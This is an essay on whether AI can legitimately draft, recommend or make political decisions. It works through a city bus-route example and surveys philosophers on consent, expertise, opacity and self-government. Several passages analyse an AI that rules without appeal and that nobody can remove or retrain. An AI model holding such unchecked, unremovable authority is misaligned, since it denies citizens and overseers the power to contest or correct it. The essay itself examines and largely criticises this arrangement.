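# AI in political decisions and social planning, and whether its role can be legitimate

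## What makes political power legitimate, and the roles an AI could be given

Artificial intelligence (AI) has a role in politics whenever a computer system does some of the work of collective decision-making, such as drafting a rule, summarising what citizens have written to their government or deciding a claim for benefits. Governments already use such systems widely. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes a 2020 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States that surveyed the use of AI across 142 federal departments, agencies and subagencies and included case studies of bodies as different as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Postal Service. The most far-reaching proposal, which is now openly disputed, is that people should give final political authority to an AI.

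Whether anyone has the right to rule by means of such a system is a separate question from how well it works. Political philosophers call the right to make binding decisions for others legitimacy. A small example shows most of the difficulties. A city has two bus routes and can afford only one. Route 4 carries more passengers, but Route 9 is the only bus to the hospital, and most of its passengers have no car. The residents disagree about which route to close, and everyone will have to live with the result.

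### Legitimacy and its substitutes

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, asks three things of any power: what its holder uses it for, how the holder uses it, and who holds it. A decision can pass the first two tests and fail the third. If a retired transport engineer consulted every resident and then announced that Route 4 would close, the choice might be wise and the consultation exemplary, and the drivers could still ignore it. Lazar's own example is the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedure impeccable. What it lacks is authorisation, the act by which the governed, or their representatives, give someone the power to decide; it owes its position to the company alone. (Lazar calls this third matter "authority" and keeps "legitimacy" for proper procedure, but most philosophers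 use "legitimacy" for the right itself.)

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use the same three questions and argue that writers on automated decisions keep answering the wrong ones. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, for instance, argue that automation weakens the legitimacy of government agencies because it erodes the expertise and efficiency that justified giving them power. Others blame inaccurate or unfair predictions. These are all faults in how an agency uses its power. If they were the only problem, a vendor could gain the right to decide people's cases by improving its software, which Stone and Mittelstadt reject. They give the example of a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly. A more prudent person might manage the friend's money far better, with the best of motives, but would still have no right to do so.

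The illustration is a little too easy, because a person's savings already have a rightful manager, while a bus network does not. Somebody has to make decisions about the network on everyone's behalf, and competence seems a good reason to pick one candidate over another. So the example supports the fairly narrow claim that skill alone gives nobody the right to decide, though it may be a reason for those who can confer that right to give it to a skilled candidate. Stone and Mittelstadt leave room for this. They allow that a grant of power can carry conditions of fairness, so that a holder who breaks them acts without right. They also allow that a good purpose can justify a particular act by an illegitimate ruler, as when South Africa's apartheid government enforced the law against murder.

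Justice also differs from legitimacy, though philosophers disagree about how far. John Rawls holds that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, while just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks a state can have either quality without the other, because it is just if the social order it imposes promotes freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). On either view, the city council could treat the hospital's patients unjustly by closing Route 9 and still have the right to close it.

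Public acceptance is the most tempting substitute for legitimacy because surveys can measure it. The sociologist Max Weber explained legitimacy through the beliefs of the ruled, and many social scientists follow him. Abiri does too, arguing that voluntary compliance depends on whether people recognise power as rightful. This perceived legitimacy has real effects, but people can misjudge an institution, as the public did with Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mistakes about automated systems, partly because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day and partly because computers seem objective.

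The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues roughly that AI needs no separate authorisation, since it enters systems that coerce people anyway. On this view, a council with an established right to close bus routes needs no further permission to use a computer. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new tool can change who holds the power. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, gave its private developer, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt ask for no fresh authorisation where neither the parties nor the power has changed, so an insurer that automates its premiums may well need none.

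### Where the right could come from

The classic modern answer is consent. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that people are by nature free and equal, so they come under another's political power only by agreeing to it. David Hume objected that actual states almost always arose from violence, and some defenders of consent appeal instead to tacit consent, which a person gives simply by staying in the country. Automated decisions make the problem worse, because valid consent must be informed and voluntary. Defendants cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and people often do not know that a system is in use, let alone how it works. Poorer people tend to have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent suits only low-stakes cases, where a person can reasonably opt out. Residents who depend on a bus can opt out of decisions about it only by moving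 house.

Rawls replaced the requirement of actual agreement with public reason, the requirement that political power rest on reasons that citizens with different outlooks could accept. A constitution therefore cannot be based on one religion's doctrines. Rawls applied public reason mainly to constitutional essentials such as equal political rights. Reuben Binns has proposed using it to settle disputes over automated decisions too, but Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can. Designers of a reoffending score must weigh needless detentions against missed offenders, and reasonable people will weigh them differently. Similarly, in the city planning its bus routes, "serve the most passengers" and "serve those with no other transport" are both reasons that anyone could accept, but they favour different routes. Public reason does count against decisions whose grounds citizens cannot follow at all.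 The philosopher John Danaher's objection to algocracy, or rule by algorithms, starts from this opacity.

Democratic authorisation is meant to settle the disagreements that public reason does not resolve. On this account, one person's deciding for others is wrong because it makes them unequal, and a procedure that gives everyone equal influence removes that wrong, whichever side wins. David Estlund objected that a coin toss is fair too. Defenders such as Thomas Christiano answer that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Equal influence need not mean a referendum on every decision. Stone and Mittelstadt, drawing on Niko Kolodny, ask that people choose their representatives, determine the policies those representatives enact and have the power to contest what they decide. The representatives can then leave technical work to experts within set limits, much as legislatures license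 insurers without fixing individual premiums. They could in principle delegate power to an AI in the same way. No real democracy achieves equal influence, because its citizens' resources are so unequal. On this account, legitimacy therefore comes in degrees, and some procedures fall too far short to confer any.

The instrumental account judges political power by its results rather than by the will of the governed. Joseph Raz gave the account its best-known form: one party has authority over another if the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first party's directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, taxpayers have reason to give a fair share to the common good, but could hardly work out and coordinate the shares by themselves. A closely related view is epistocracy, rule by those who know most, which goes back to Plato.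 Of the four accounts, the instrumental one is the most favourable to AI, because an AI that reliably chose better than the council would have some claim to rule. The account is most persuasive in emergencies. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter both ask whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act.

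Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having the right to command the "expert/boss fallacy", a point that Rost (2026) applies to AI in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes an expert, whose advice the layperson is free to ignore, from a political authority, which imposes duties. Raz replies that knowledge may be necessary for authority even if it is not sufficient. Peter, quoted in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, objects that if legitimacy depends on the facts about good outcomes, a decision might be legitimate although nobody can judge that it is. This seems to me a reason for caution in the bus city, where residents can check whether the buses run on time but disagree about what would make closing Route 9 a good outcome. Under Raz's formula, a transport planner who knew better than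 the AI would also have no duty to follow it, though the planner's neighbours might.

### Input, throughput and output

Scholars of the European Union sort the same considerations by stage of government. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from effective policies and good results. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* links the two to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". Vivien Schmidt and others added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) judges it by how accountable policy-makers are and how transparent, inclusive and open their procedures are.

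Scholars often assume that good results can make up for limited participation, and that broad participation can make up for poor results. According to Schmidt and Wood, good procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure can discredit both. For example, a careful consultation would not justify a closure that cut patients off from care against voters' wishes, but a rigged consultation would discredit even the right decision.

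AI could help or harm at each stage. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) cites trials in which an algorithm assigned refugees to places to live and raised their employment by 40 to 70 per cent compared with human-led assignment. This is a large gain in output, but it doesn't show whether the refugees had any say in the criteria (input) or could follow the reasoning (throughput). Starke and Lünich name both as weak points of automated decisions. In their own experiment on perceived legitimacy, respondents tended to reject an AI as sole decision-maker.

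### Five roles in one decision

The larger an AI's part in the bus decision, the more justification it needs. From smallest to largest, its role could be drafting, summarizing opinion, recommending, deciding subject to appeal, or ruling without appeal. Accountability is a practical test for each role. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability to AI: others can observe the decision-maker's conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences.

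Suppose first that the transport office has an AI draft three options: close Route 4, close Route 9, or close Route 9 and run a weekly hospital shuttle. The council debates them and votes. The head of the office answers to the council for the draft, and the councillors answer to the voters for the choice. This arrangement is vulnerable to agenda control, the power to influence a result by choosing the options or the order in which people vote on them. If the draft omits a better fourth option, nobody may think to ask why.

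Summarizing public opinion requires judgment, though the role looks just as modest. Suppose an AI reads two thousand letters and reports that most residents want to keep Route 4. The office that commissioned the summary answers for it, and residents who kept copies of their letters can at least check whether it included their own point. But much of the result depends on choices that look clerical, such as whether three hundred copies of a form letter count as three hundred opinions, or whether a patient's desperation outweighs a commuter's mild preference. Unless an official takes responsibility for those choices, the software makes them by default.

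When the AI recommends closing Route 9 and an official signs, the official is formally responsible. How meaningful that responsibility is depends on whether the official had the time and knowledge to refuse. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS scores but required written warnings about their limits and barred judges from treating a score as decisive. The court could not verify the method because it was a trade secret, and Rost finds no structured forum in which either the developer or the jurisdiction must justify an error. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades systems by the role left to the user and lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems for users who only approve. An official who signs every recommendation has in effect given the AI the next role up without telling anyone.

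An AI whose decisions can be appealed would close Route 9 itself, and the closure would stand unless residents persuaded a tribunal or council committee to reverse it. The council is accountable for delegating the decision, and the appeal body for its review. This role depends on contestability, the ability of a person affected by a decision to learn its grounds, challenge it and get it changed. Appeals work best against individual errors, such as a wrongly refused benefit. A bus closure is a dispute over priorities, so the council's power to take the decision back from the AI probably matters more than any tribunal. Democracies already let central banks and regulators make binding decisions, and Rost attributes the success of such delegation to the delegating body's ability to monitor the agent, assess its performance and revoke its power.

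*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) holds that algorithms should assist political decision-makers and never replace them, because in a democracy the final decision rests with the people. The premise is sound, but it does not quite rule out letting an AI make decisions. If an elected council can overrule the AI and withdraw its mandate, the people's representatives still have the final say.

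In the fifth role, the AI decides whether the city's buses should aim to carry many passengers or provide an essential service for a few, and nobody can remove it. It might publish and explain its reasons, but no body could impose consequences on it, so Bovens's third condition is not met. On the democratic account, a founding referendum would not make this legitimate, because people must keep the power to choose and contest. The arrangement also fails under Pettit's theory, even if the AI is benevolent, because freedom requires that nobody have an unchecked capacity to interfere. It might be legitimate on the instrumental account, but Raz restricted that account to cases where subjects can still evaluate the authority's performance, and Rost doubts that people could do this with an AI far more capable than themselves. The AI's permanence undermines legitimacy more than its power to set aims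 does, because a council that let an AI choose the aims for a year and could then dismiss it would still be answerable to voters.

Technical scales of autonomy do not capture this difference. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes systems that support a person from those with a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies these levels to AI incidents according to who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. An AI whose route closures can later be appealed and one that nobody can ever overrule could both count as human-out-of-the-loop, though they are very different politically.

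### Influence without a role

In each of the five roles, someone has decided to give the AI a part, but much of AI's influence on politics involves no such decision. Residents might ask a chatbot which route deserves saving, or read about the closure in a feed that an algorithm has ranked. A councillor's aide might paste an AI's summary into a briefing without telling anyone. Together these could swing the vote, yet the council would have no delegation to revoke. The aide is accountable to the councillor, and the chatbot's maker is accountable to its customers and regulators, but nobody is accountable to the city for the combined effect.

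Abiri sees the same gap in search engines and social media, where private firms set rules with public consequences. Their appeals procedures can improve how they use that power without explaining why they should have it. This problem can arise even when a government chooses a tool openly, as the British government did when it tried out GOV.UK Chat, a ChatGPT-powered assistant for questions about government services. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that this also gave a private company control over the public's ability to deal with its own government.

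Influence is not wrong in itself, since newspapers and persuasive neighbours sway votes without anyone's authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect other people's interests. A resident who hears a chatbot's view and then makes up their own mind is hardly under its power in that sense. That is harder to say when one company decides what the chatbot will tell every resident about the closure and most of them have nowhere else to ask.

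## Philosophical arguments for and against decisions made by machines

The main argument for letting machines make political decisions is that they would decide better than people do. Most opponents grant this, at least for the sake of argument, and still object, so the dispute is largely about whether better decisions are enough to justify handing them over to machines. Some objections depend on faults that engineers might fix, such as a system's inability to explain its decisions, while others would apply to any machine, however well it worked.

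### The argument from competence

Human politicians often put their own interests before the public's, and even the honest ones can absorb only so much information. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks whether machines should make policy instead. A technocracy is a government in which technical experts hold power, and here the experts would be AI systems. The argument is short:

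1. A society should judge its policies by its own fundamental values, and the first task of politics is to settle what those are.
2. It should adopt the policies that do best by those values.
3. In some fields, including engineering and the management of the economy, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.
4. AI should therefore have the power to choose and carry out policy.

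Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough to make policy, and so uses a thought experiment about a "magical decision box". A society finds a box of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and produces policies. In rigorous trials, its policies beat those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how the box reaches them. Sætra considers five reasons not to use the box and concludes that none is decisive.

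Two objections concern participation. The first is that people may need politics to live well, since humans are, as Aristotle thought, political animals. The second is that people may refuse to accept a government in which they have no part. Sætra replies that most people take little part now, because representatives and bureaucrats make nearly all the decisions. An AI system would leave citizens to choose the goals, which are easier to follow than the details of tax law, so more of them might take part. Citizens could also help to build the system. In a project called WeBuildAI, participants helped to design an algorithm for transporting donated food, and the service became more efficient and its results seemed fairer.

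Another objection is that machines have no morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out even a car's brake assistance, and that a machine incapable of morality is also incapable of immorality. The second point is weaker than it sounds, since a badly designed machine can do as much harm as a corrupt minister without having any motive. Sætra thinks the real worry is who answers for the harm, and proposes either a human council to supervise the machine or legal liability for its producers. Politicians could judge an opaque machine by what it is likely to achieve, as they already judge tax reforms whose technical economics they rarely follow.

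These replies compare the machine with existing governments, which seems reasonable when the complaint is about opacity but less so when it is about participation. Voters who can't follow a finance minister's reasoning can still help to vote the minister out, but they can't remove the box unless somebody builds a way to do it. Sætra accepts this and defends the machine only on certain conditions. Citizens must keep control of society's values, and there must be supervision and a backup in case the system fails, because sudden change can disrupt machine-learning models, as the Covid-19 pandemic did. Sætra thinks we should simply use a box made by God, but a real AI needs closer supervision because it is made by people, many of them in business for profit. The proposal is therefore for an AI that people can overrule. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an interview on the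 podcast Pondering AI, Sætra warns against going "all out" on technocracy.

The argument is weakest where it separates values, which people choose, from policies, which the machine chooses. Suppose the city council tells an AI to weigh both passenger numbers and hospital access. Somebody still has to decide how many delayed commuters are equivalent to one missed appointment, which is most of what the residents were arguing about. The council has more or less chosen the route itself if it sets that figure, and has left a choice of values to the AI if it doesn't. Sætra concedes, following the philosopher Arne Næss, that technical questions are also political, but a council that took this seriously would have to do far more of the work itself than the argument suggests.

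### The argument from opacity

The best-known argument against decisions made by machines comes from Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Danaher was worried about ordinary systems in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people inside those systems can do, not about computers seizing power. The main example is an Amazon warehouse. Human storekeepers used to group similar items together. Amazon's "chaotic storage" algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, which reduces waste and moves stock faster, but workers can then find things only by following a route that the algorithm plots for them. They know what the system is for but cannot understand how it works. Danaher fears that public administration will become just as hard to understand as governments adopt useful systems one at a time.

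Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Algocracy relies on algorithms.
2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. People cannot understand an opaque procedure, and so cannot take an informed part in it.
4. Where people cannot understand a government's decisions or take an informed part in them, those decisions are not legitimate.
5. So opacity undermines legitimacy.
6. So algocracy undermines legitimacy.

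The claim that legitimacy requires understanding is open to question. A strict version would make nearly every government illegitimate, since few citizens know how their tax authority picks returns to audit, with or without a computer. A milder version is easier to accept: when people cannot understand a decision, that counts against its legitimacy, and the government owes them a justification for proceeding anyway. Danaher is closer to this position, holding that both results and procedures matter to legitimacy and speaking of a "threat" rather than a refutation. Danaher also takes the benefits seriously. For example, tax agencies are short of staff, and algorithms can find patterns of evasion that no inspector would notice.

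Automated decision-making may also have procedural benefits. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suspects that this is why privileged majorities dislike it. Danaher is more cautious, because programmers can build their own biases into a system when they translate a task into code, but thinks that careful designers could reduce the problem.

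Danaher says citizens need to know more than that an audit program looks for likely tax evaders. If the state is to treat them as moral equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses against them, though not every line of code. This is difficult because companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems generate rules that their own programmers struggle to interpret, and each program interacts with many others written by different teams. Publishing the code would address only the secrecy. Reading it takes training, and the people most affected by a benefits algorithm often have the least time and money to get that training.

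Defenders of algorithms reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer reviewed research on judicial decisions in 2010 and found that judges' stated reasons were an unreliable guide to what had influenced their sentences. In one of the studies, on bail, judges described weighing a complex set of factors but in practice mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. This removes much of the human judge's supposed advantage, but not all of it. A defendant can appeal against the reasons a judge gives even if they were not the real ones, and a judge whose reasons must stand up on appeal has less freedom to decide badly.

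In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the duties that rulers owe the public. For instance, an official who conceals why a claimant lost a benefit may be breaking a duty to give reasons. But algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov therefore concludes that the standards for human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and that opponents of algocracy need a new basis for their case.

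The first part of this seems right, and it explains why an opaque system is less troubling in a warehouse than in a benefits office. The second part supports defenders of algocracy less than it might appear to. If a council owes its residents reasons, it still owes them after it installs an algorithm, and it can hardly escape that duty by passing the decision to a system that has no duties to anyone. Volkov's conclusion is strongest where no human body remains responsible, as in the fifth role, ruling without appeal.

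Danaher also considers remedies and finds them mostly inadequate. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But human review works only if a human can interpret the system, and usually only a specialist can, so rule by algorithms becomes rule by experts. Experts are at least easier to question. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues in which human technocracy and AI both promise efficient, evidence-based results, but AI can make decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account. Another remedy Danaher considers is for citizens to turn cameras and sensors on the officials who watch them, but this would give them more data without helping them understand it.

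Danaher also considers personal AI assistants, but worries that people would defer to them. In chess teams that paired a human with a computer, a top-ranked human could be a disadvantage, because strong players second-guessed the machine. Danaher thought the most promising combination was a legal right to review together with technologies that raise people's own mental abilities, though these technologies might not arrive in time. The assistants look more promising now than they did in 2016, since a chatbot can explain a regulation to almost anyone, but citizens would still be relying on one system's account of another.

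### Knowing best and being in charge

Even a machine that explained itself perfectly would face Estlund's expert/boss objection. Viehoff notes in *Authority and Expertise* that most people oppose rule by experts, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out the argument for such rule: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers, or hold that ordinary people know them as well as anyone. Estlund thinks neither reply is conclusive and instead rejects the claim that those who know the answers should rule.

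*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) argues that a doctor's expertise is a good reason to take the doctor's advice, but that the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Since few citizens have consented to the state, Estlund requires a justification for its power that every "qualified" point of view could accept. This standard gives no weight to objections from people who want to subordinate other races, but it still counts objections from people who are merely mistaken. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, the state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that he has this access. Similarly, the AI might be right about Route 9 while a sensible resident doubts that its developers gave it a sound idea of the public good.

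In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund, however, defends democracy by comparing it to a jury, not by appealing to numbers. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the truth, far more often than a random choice would, and do so by a method that people can accept. Estlund argues that democracy is the most accurate procedure that people can accept, though others that fail this test may be more accurate.

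Caplan's charge of circularity is harder to answer. Some reasonable people seriously doubt voters' judgement, and if reasonable doubt is enough to disqualify an expert, it is not obvious why it doesn't disqualify an electorate. Estlund needs to explain why equal votes are the default and why departures from them require special justification. That explanation probably has to come from the equality of citizens, which is a separate argument.

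The political philosopher Jason Brennan turns Estlund's question around, in an argument that *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* calls clever. Knowledge may not entitle anyone to rule, but ignorance might disqualify people from ruling others, and Brennan concludes that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. Applied to AI government, this might be a reason to remove incompetent councillors, but it would not justify putting an AI in their place, because something would still have to make the AI the boss. In Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund allows that there can be legitimate bosses and that the question sometimes has a good answer. For a machine, the obvious candidate is that the people it governs have chosen it.

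### Authorisation and self-government

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, starts from Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with legislatures of citizens chosen by lot, each responsible for a single subject such as farming or tax. Each legislature would have about 300 members, who would serve three-year terms and be advised by experts. Guerrero argues that they would govern better than politicians and be more responsive to public opinion, partly because lobbyists would rarely find it worth the money to capture them. Slater points out that if responsiveness and good government are all that matters, a good enough AI would be better still.

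Slater calls this AI Landru, after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. It learns what the population wants from surveys or social media and drafts policies that nearly everyone thinks superior to those of the politicians, who begin to copy them. Years later a politician departs from its advice, with bad results, and the angry public votes in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. By stipulation its policies are what people would choose if they had perfect information and unlimited time to think. Slater argues that something is still missing:

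1. A society is autonomous only if it is the author of its important decisions.
2. It is the author of a decision only if it authorises that decision with some understanding of what it is and why it is a good one.
3. Under Landru, the public no longer authorises policies. It merely gets the ones it would have wanted.
4. So a society under Landru loses autonomy, however good its policies are.

For example, an office assistant who orders new furniture without asking wrongs the employer, even if the employer would have asked for the same furniture the next day. If the employer has let the assistant decide what to order, the assistant does nothing wrong, but the employer still has not made the decision.

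The public authorised Landru by referendum, but Slater argues that a single vote isn't enough, because autonomy belongs to a life as a whole, so the public must keep giving its authorisation. Slater doesn't say how often, but holds that an occasional say is too little. The public must also be informed, which rules out an AI that nobody can interpret. The explanations need not be simple enough for everyone, as long as some people can understand them and explain them to the rest. Within those limits, Slater is quite open to AI. An AI could draft policies for a public vote, much as Ireland used a citizens' assembly to set the question for its abortion referendum.

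A sceptic might ask whether a city can be the author of its life as a person can. Slater assumes that similar conditions apply to groups, without settling what a group agent is. A resident who campaigned for Route 9 and lost will not feel like the author of its closure, whether Landru or an ordinary vote decided it. People also delegate important matters without giving up their autonomy, such as when they let a fund manager they could dismiss handle their pensions. So the argument shows that citizens must be able to follow the decisions that matter most and have a regular chance to change them, not that they must approve each bus route. An elected council supervising an AI could meet these conditions.

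### Questions that calculation does not settle

*The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (Innerarity, 2023) seems to make the stronger claim that AI can never do the central work of politics. On this view, a government that handed that work over anyway would get a series of bad decisions.

Innerarity argues that algorithms need well-defined problems and reduce the world to binary categories, while politics deals with ambiguous situations in which people dispute even what the problem is. Innerarity adds that a child can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number. This describes older, rule-based software and some early machine learning fairly well, but not current language models, which routinely handle vague requests and conflicting evidence and can point out that a question is badly framed. The limits of AI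 in 2023 are also not enough to show what it will never be able to do.

Innerarity's other argument has held up better. He argues that politics begins when the experts have given their advice and the data has been collected, but it is still unclear what to do. An AI could predict to the minute how much longer patients would travel if Route 9 closed, and how many commuters would buy cars if Route 4 closed. Residents could accept every figure and still disagree about what to do, and no amount of computing power would settle that disagreement.

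Calculation could settle more disputes than Innerarity suggests. If all the residents want patients to reach the hospital on time, and disagree only about whether a weekly shuttle would be enough, a good forecast might end the argument. When calculation can't settle a dispute, people can't calculate the answer either, so the lack of a formula doesn't explain why the residents should choose rather than a machine or a coin toss. Innerarity's explanation is that democracy owes its ultimate legitimacy to popular authorisation rather than to the quality of its decisions. But that is a claim about who is entitled to decide, so the "epistemic" argument relies on a moral premise much like Slater's.

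### What democracy is for

Proposals to automate politics differ in what they try to fix, and Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, shows that each depends on a view of what makes democracy valuable. The most conventional proposal is to let AI stand for election. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built another, SAM, with similar ambitions. The aim is to keep elections but replace human candidates, because they get tired, lie and take bribes. Lechterman objects that a politician's job includes negotiating, managing staff and exercising judgement, which no chatbot could do unsupervised. Because this objection is about skill, it gets weaker as AI agents take on longer and more varied work.

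The physicist César Hidalgo wants to give every citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's views, to negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. His supporters see representation itself as the problem, and regard it as a workaround for countries too large to vote on everything. Lechterman replies that good representatives do more than pass on preferences. They can draw on expertise and must compete for the approval of all their constituents, whereas direct democracy may favour people with more education and free time.

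Jamie Susskind's "data democracy" would go further, supplementing or replacing votes with the data people generate by shopping, travelling and searching online. That makes sense if the purpose of politics is to satisfy preferences, since a vote every few years contains little information about them. But people often don't endorse the preferences their browsing reveals, and some preferences, such as a wish to dominate others, deserve no weight. Both schemes also leave out deliberation. A commuter might change sides after hearing a patient describe the journey to hospital without Route 9, a change the commuter's purchase history would not have predicted.

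Lechterman's last case is an imaginary "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want and decides when that matters. Lechterman argues that if democracy is valuable only because it tends to produce peace, prosperity and respect for rights, then handing power to the algocrat would be a moral obligation as soon as it reliably did better.

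Relational egalitarians, who value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, think they can avoid this conclusion. They argue that rule by a superior denies everyone else equal standing by treating them as less wise or less worthy of consideration, and that good policies do not make up for this.

Lechterman doubts that the egalitarian objection to dictatorship works against a machine. A dictator lives among the people and receives privileges and deference from them. A machine would do neither, and no citizen would have more power than any other. Sætra makes a similar point about technocracy, which would exclude everyone equally from making policy. Both replies assume that nobody holds power through the machine. Sætra admits elsewhere that putting an AI in power in some sense puts its creators in power, and Danaher says much the same of the people who design algorithms. If a company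 can retrain the AI that runs a city's buses, the company's engineers have power over their neighbours that nobody voted to give them, which is the kind of hierarchy egalitarians oppose.

If nobody could retrain the system, citizens would be equal to one another roughly as an absolute monarch's subjects are, and they would have no way to contest its decisions. *Erasing Agonism (2026)* argues that algorithmic governance suppresses contestation even more than Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign. Because the citizens are equal in rank, this objection is closer to Pettit's objection to unchecked power, and it applies whether or not the ruler is human.

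Lechterman finds it a more promising argument that people ruled by an AI would be alienated from their society, because its laws would not come from their own agency even if they served everyone's interests. It is uncertain how much this matters, and Lechterman concedes that many people might accept such alienation in return for a large reduction in injustice. In a lecture at the University of Oslo, Sætra similarly said that if human involvement in politics really is important, its supporters may need new and stronger arguments for it.

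### If the machine were perfect

If an AI always found the policy that best served the city's values and could explain its choice to any adult who asked, Volkov's worry about concealed reasons and much of Danaher's objection would disappear, since nothing would be opaque. Danaher's point about participation would remain, because a resident can understand exactly why Route 9 closed and still have had no part in the decision. Complaints about bias and error would also disappear, but only if residents knew the AI was free of both, and it could be free of both without their knowing.

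Estlund's objection depends on reasonable doubt, so a perfect machine could weaken it on some questions. After twenty years of accurate forecasts, it might be unreasonable to doubt the AI's estimate of passenger numbers. Doubts about values are different, because a resident who thinks the sick should come first and one who wants to help the largest number could each understand the AI's explanation perfectly and still reject its conclusion. It isn't clear what perfect competence would mean here, and this is the part of Innerarity's argument that doesn't depend on the limits of technology. The phrase "the city's values" obscures the problem because it implies that the city has a single set of values.

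Slater's argument against rule without appeal does not depend on the machine making mistakes, so it still applies to a perfect machine. A perfect machine would, however, make the objection much easier to satisfy, because people can properly authorise a policy only when someone can explain it to them. The equality objection depends on who controls the machine, and a company could own a perfect AI as easily as a flawed one.

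An instrumentalist who accepted the assumption would have no objections left. Everyone else would have to weigh self-government against the good the machine could do, and the remaining arguments do not imply that self-government should always take priority. The two hardly conflict in the case of the buses. The AI could publish its recommendation and reasons, the council could vote, and if the advice was as good as supposed, the council would usually accept it. The council would sometimes reject good advice, but that is tolerable for a bus route. In an epidemic, where a week's delay might kill thousands of people, there is a much better case for letting the machine act first and giving the council the power to reverse its decision afterwards.

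## How AI would plan an economy or a public policy

To respond to an epidemic or recommend a bus route, an AI needs a way to turn facts about a city into a decision. Engineers and economists usually treat this as optimisation. They write a formula that scores outcomes, then look for the policy with the highest score. The method is much the same for a bus fare and an income tax, and for a century some socialists have hoped to run a whole economy in a similar way.

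### The planning loop

Suppose the council asks an AI to set its bus fares. The work has six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Gather data. The AI collects ticket sales, incomes and journey times. People who gave up on the bus because it cost too much bought no tickets, so the sales records miss them.
2. Model how people respond. The AI estimates how many passengers each fare would attract or drive away. Old data can mislead it, because people adapted to the old fares and will adapt again to the new ones. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.
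3. Choose an objective function, the formula that tells the system which outcomes count as better. The formula may leave out something that residents care about, or give it a weight they would reject.
4. Search. The computer tries out a vast number of fare tables on the model and keeps the one that scores best. A thorough search also finds the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that pensioners will pay any price, the winning table will charge pensioners a lot.
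5. Apply the policy. Drivers and officials may carry it out late or only in part, and somebody still has to decide who qualifies for a reduced fare.
6. Observe the results and start again. Some harms take years to appear, and the AI may credit its fares with extra passengers who really came because petrol was expensive.

People also learn what the system rewards. If the council pays the bus company for punctuality, the company can raise its punctuality figure by running its buses better, but also by padding the timetable or driving past waiting passengers. A measure becomes less reliable once somebody's income depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Adjusting the plan more often doesn't solve this, because the company can look for a new loophole as soon as the AI closes the old one. The company would find it harder to game the system if the AI also checked complaints and passenger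 counts.

Better data and faster computers help with most of this list, but they do little to help choose the objective function, which is the political decision.

### The socialist calculation debate

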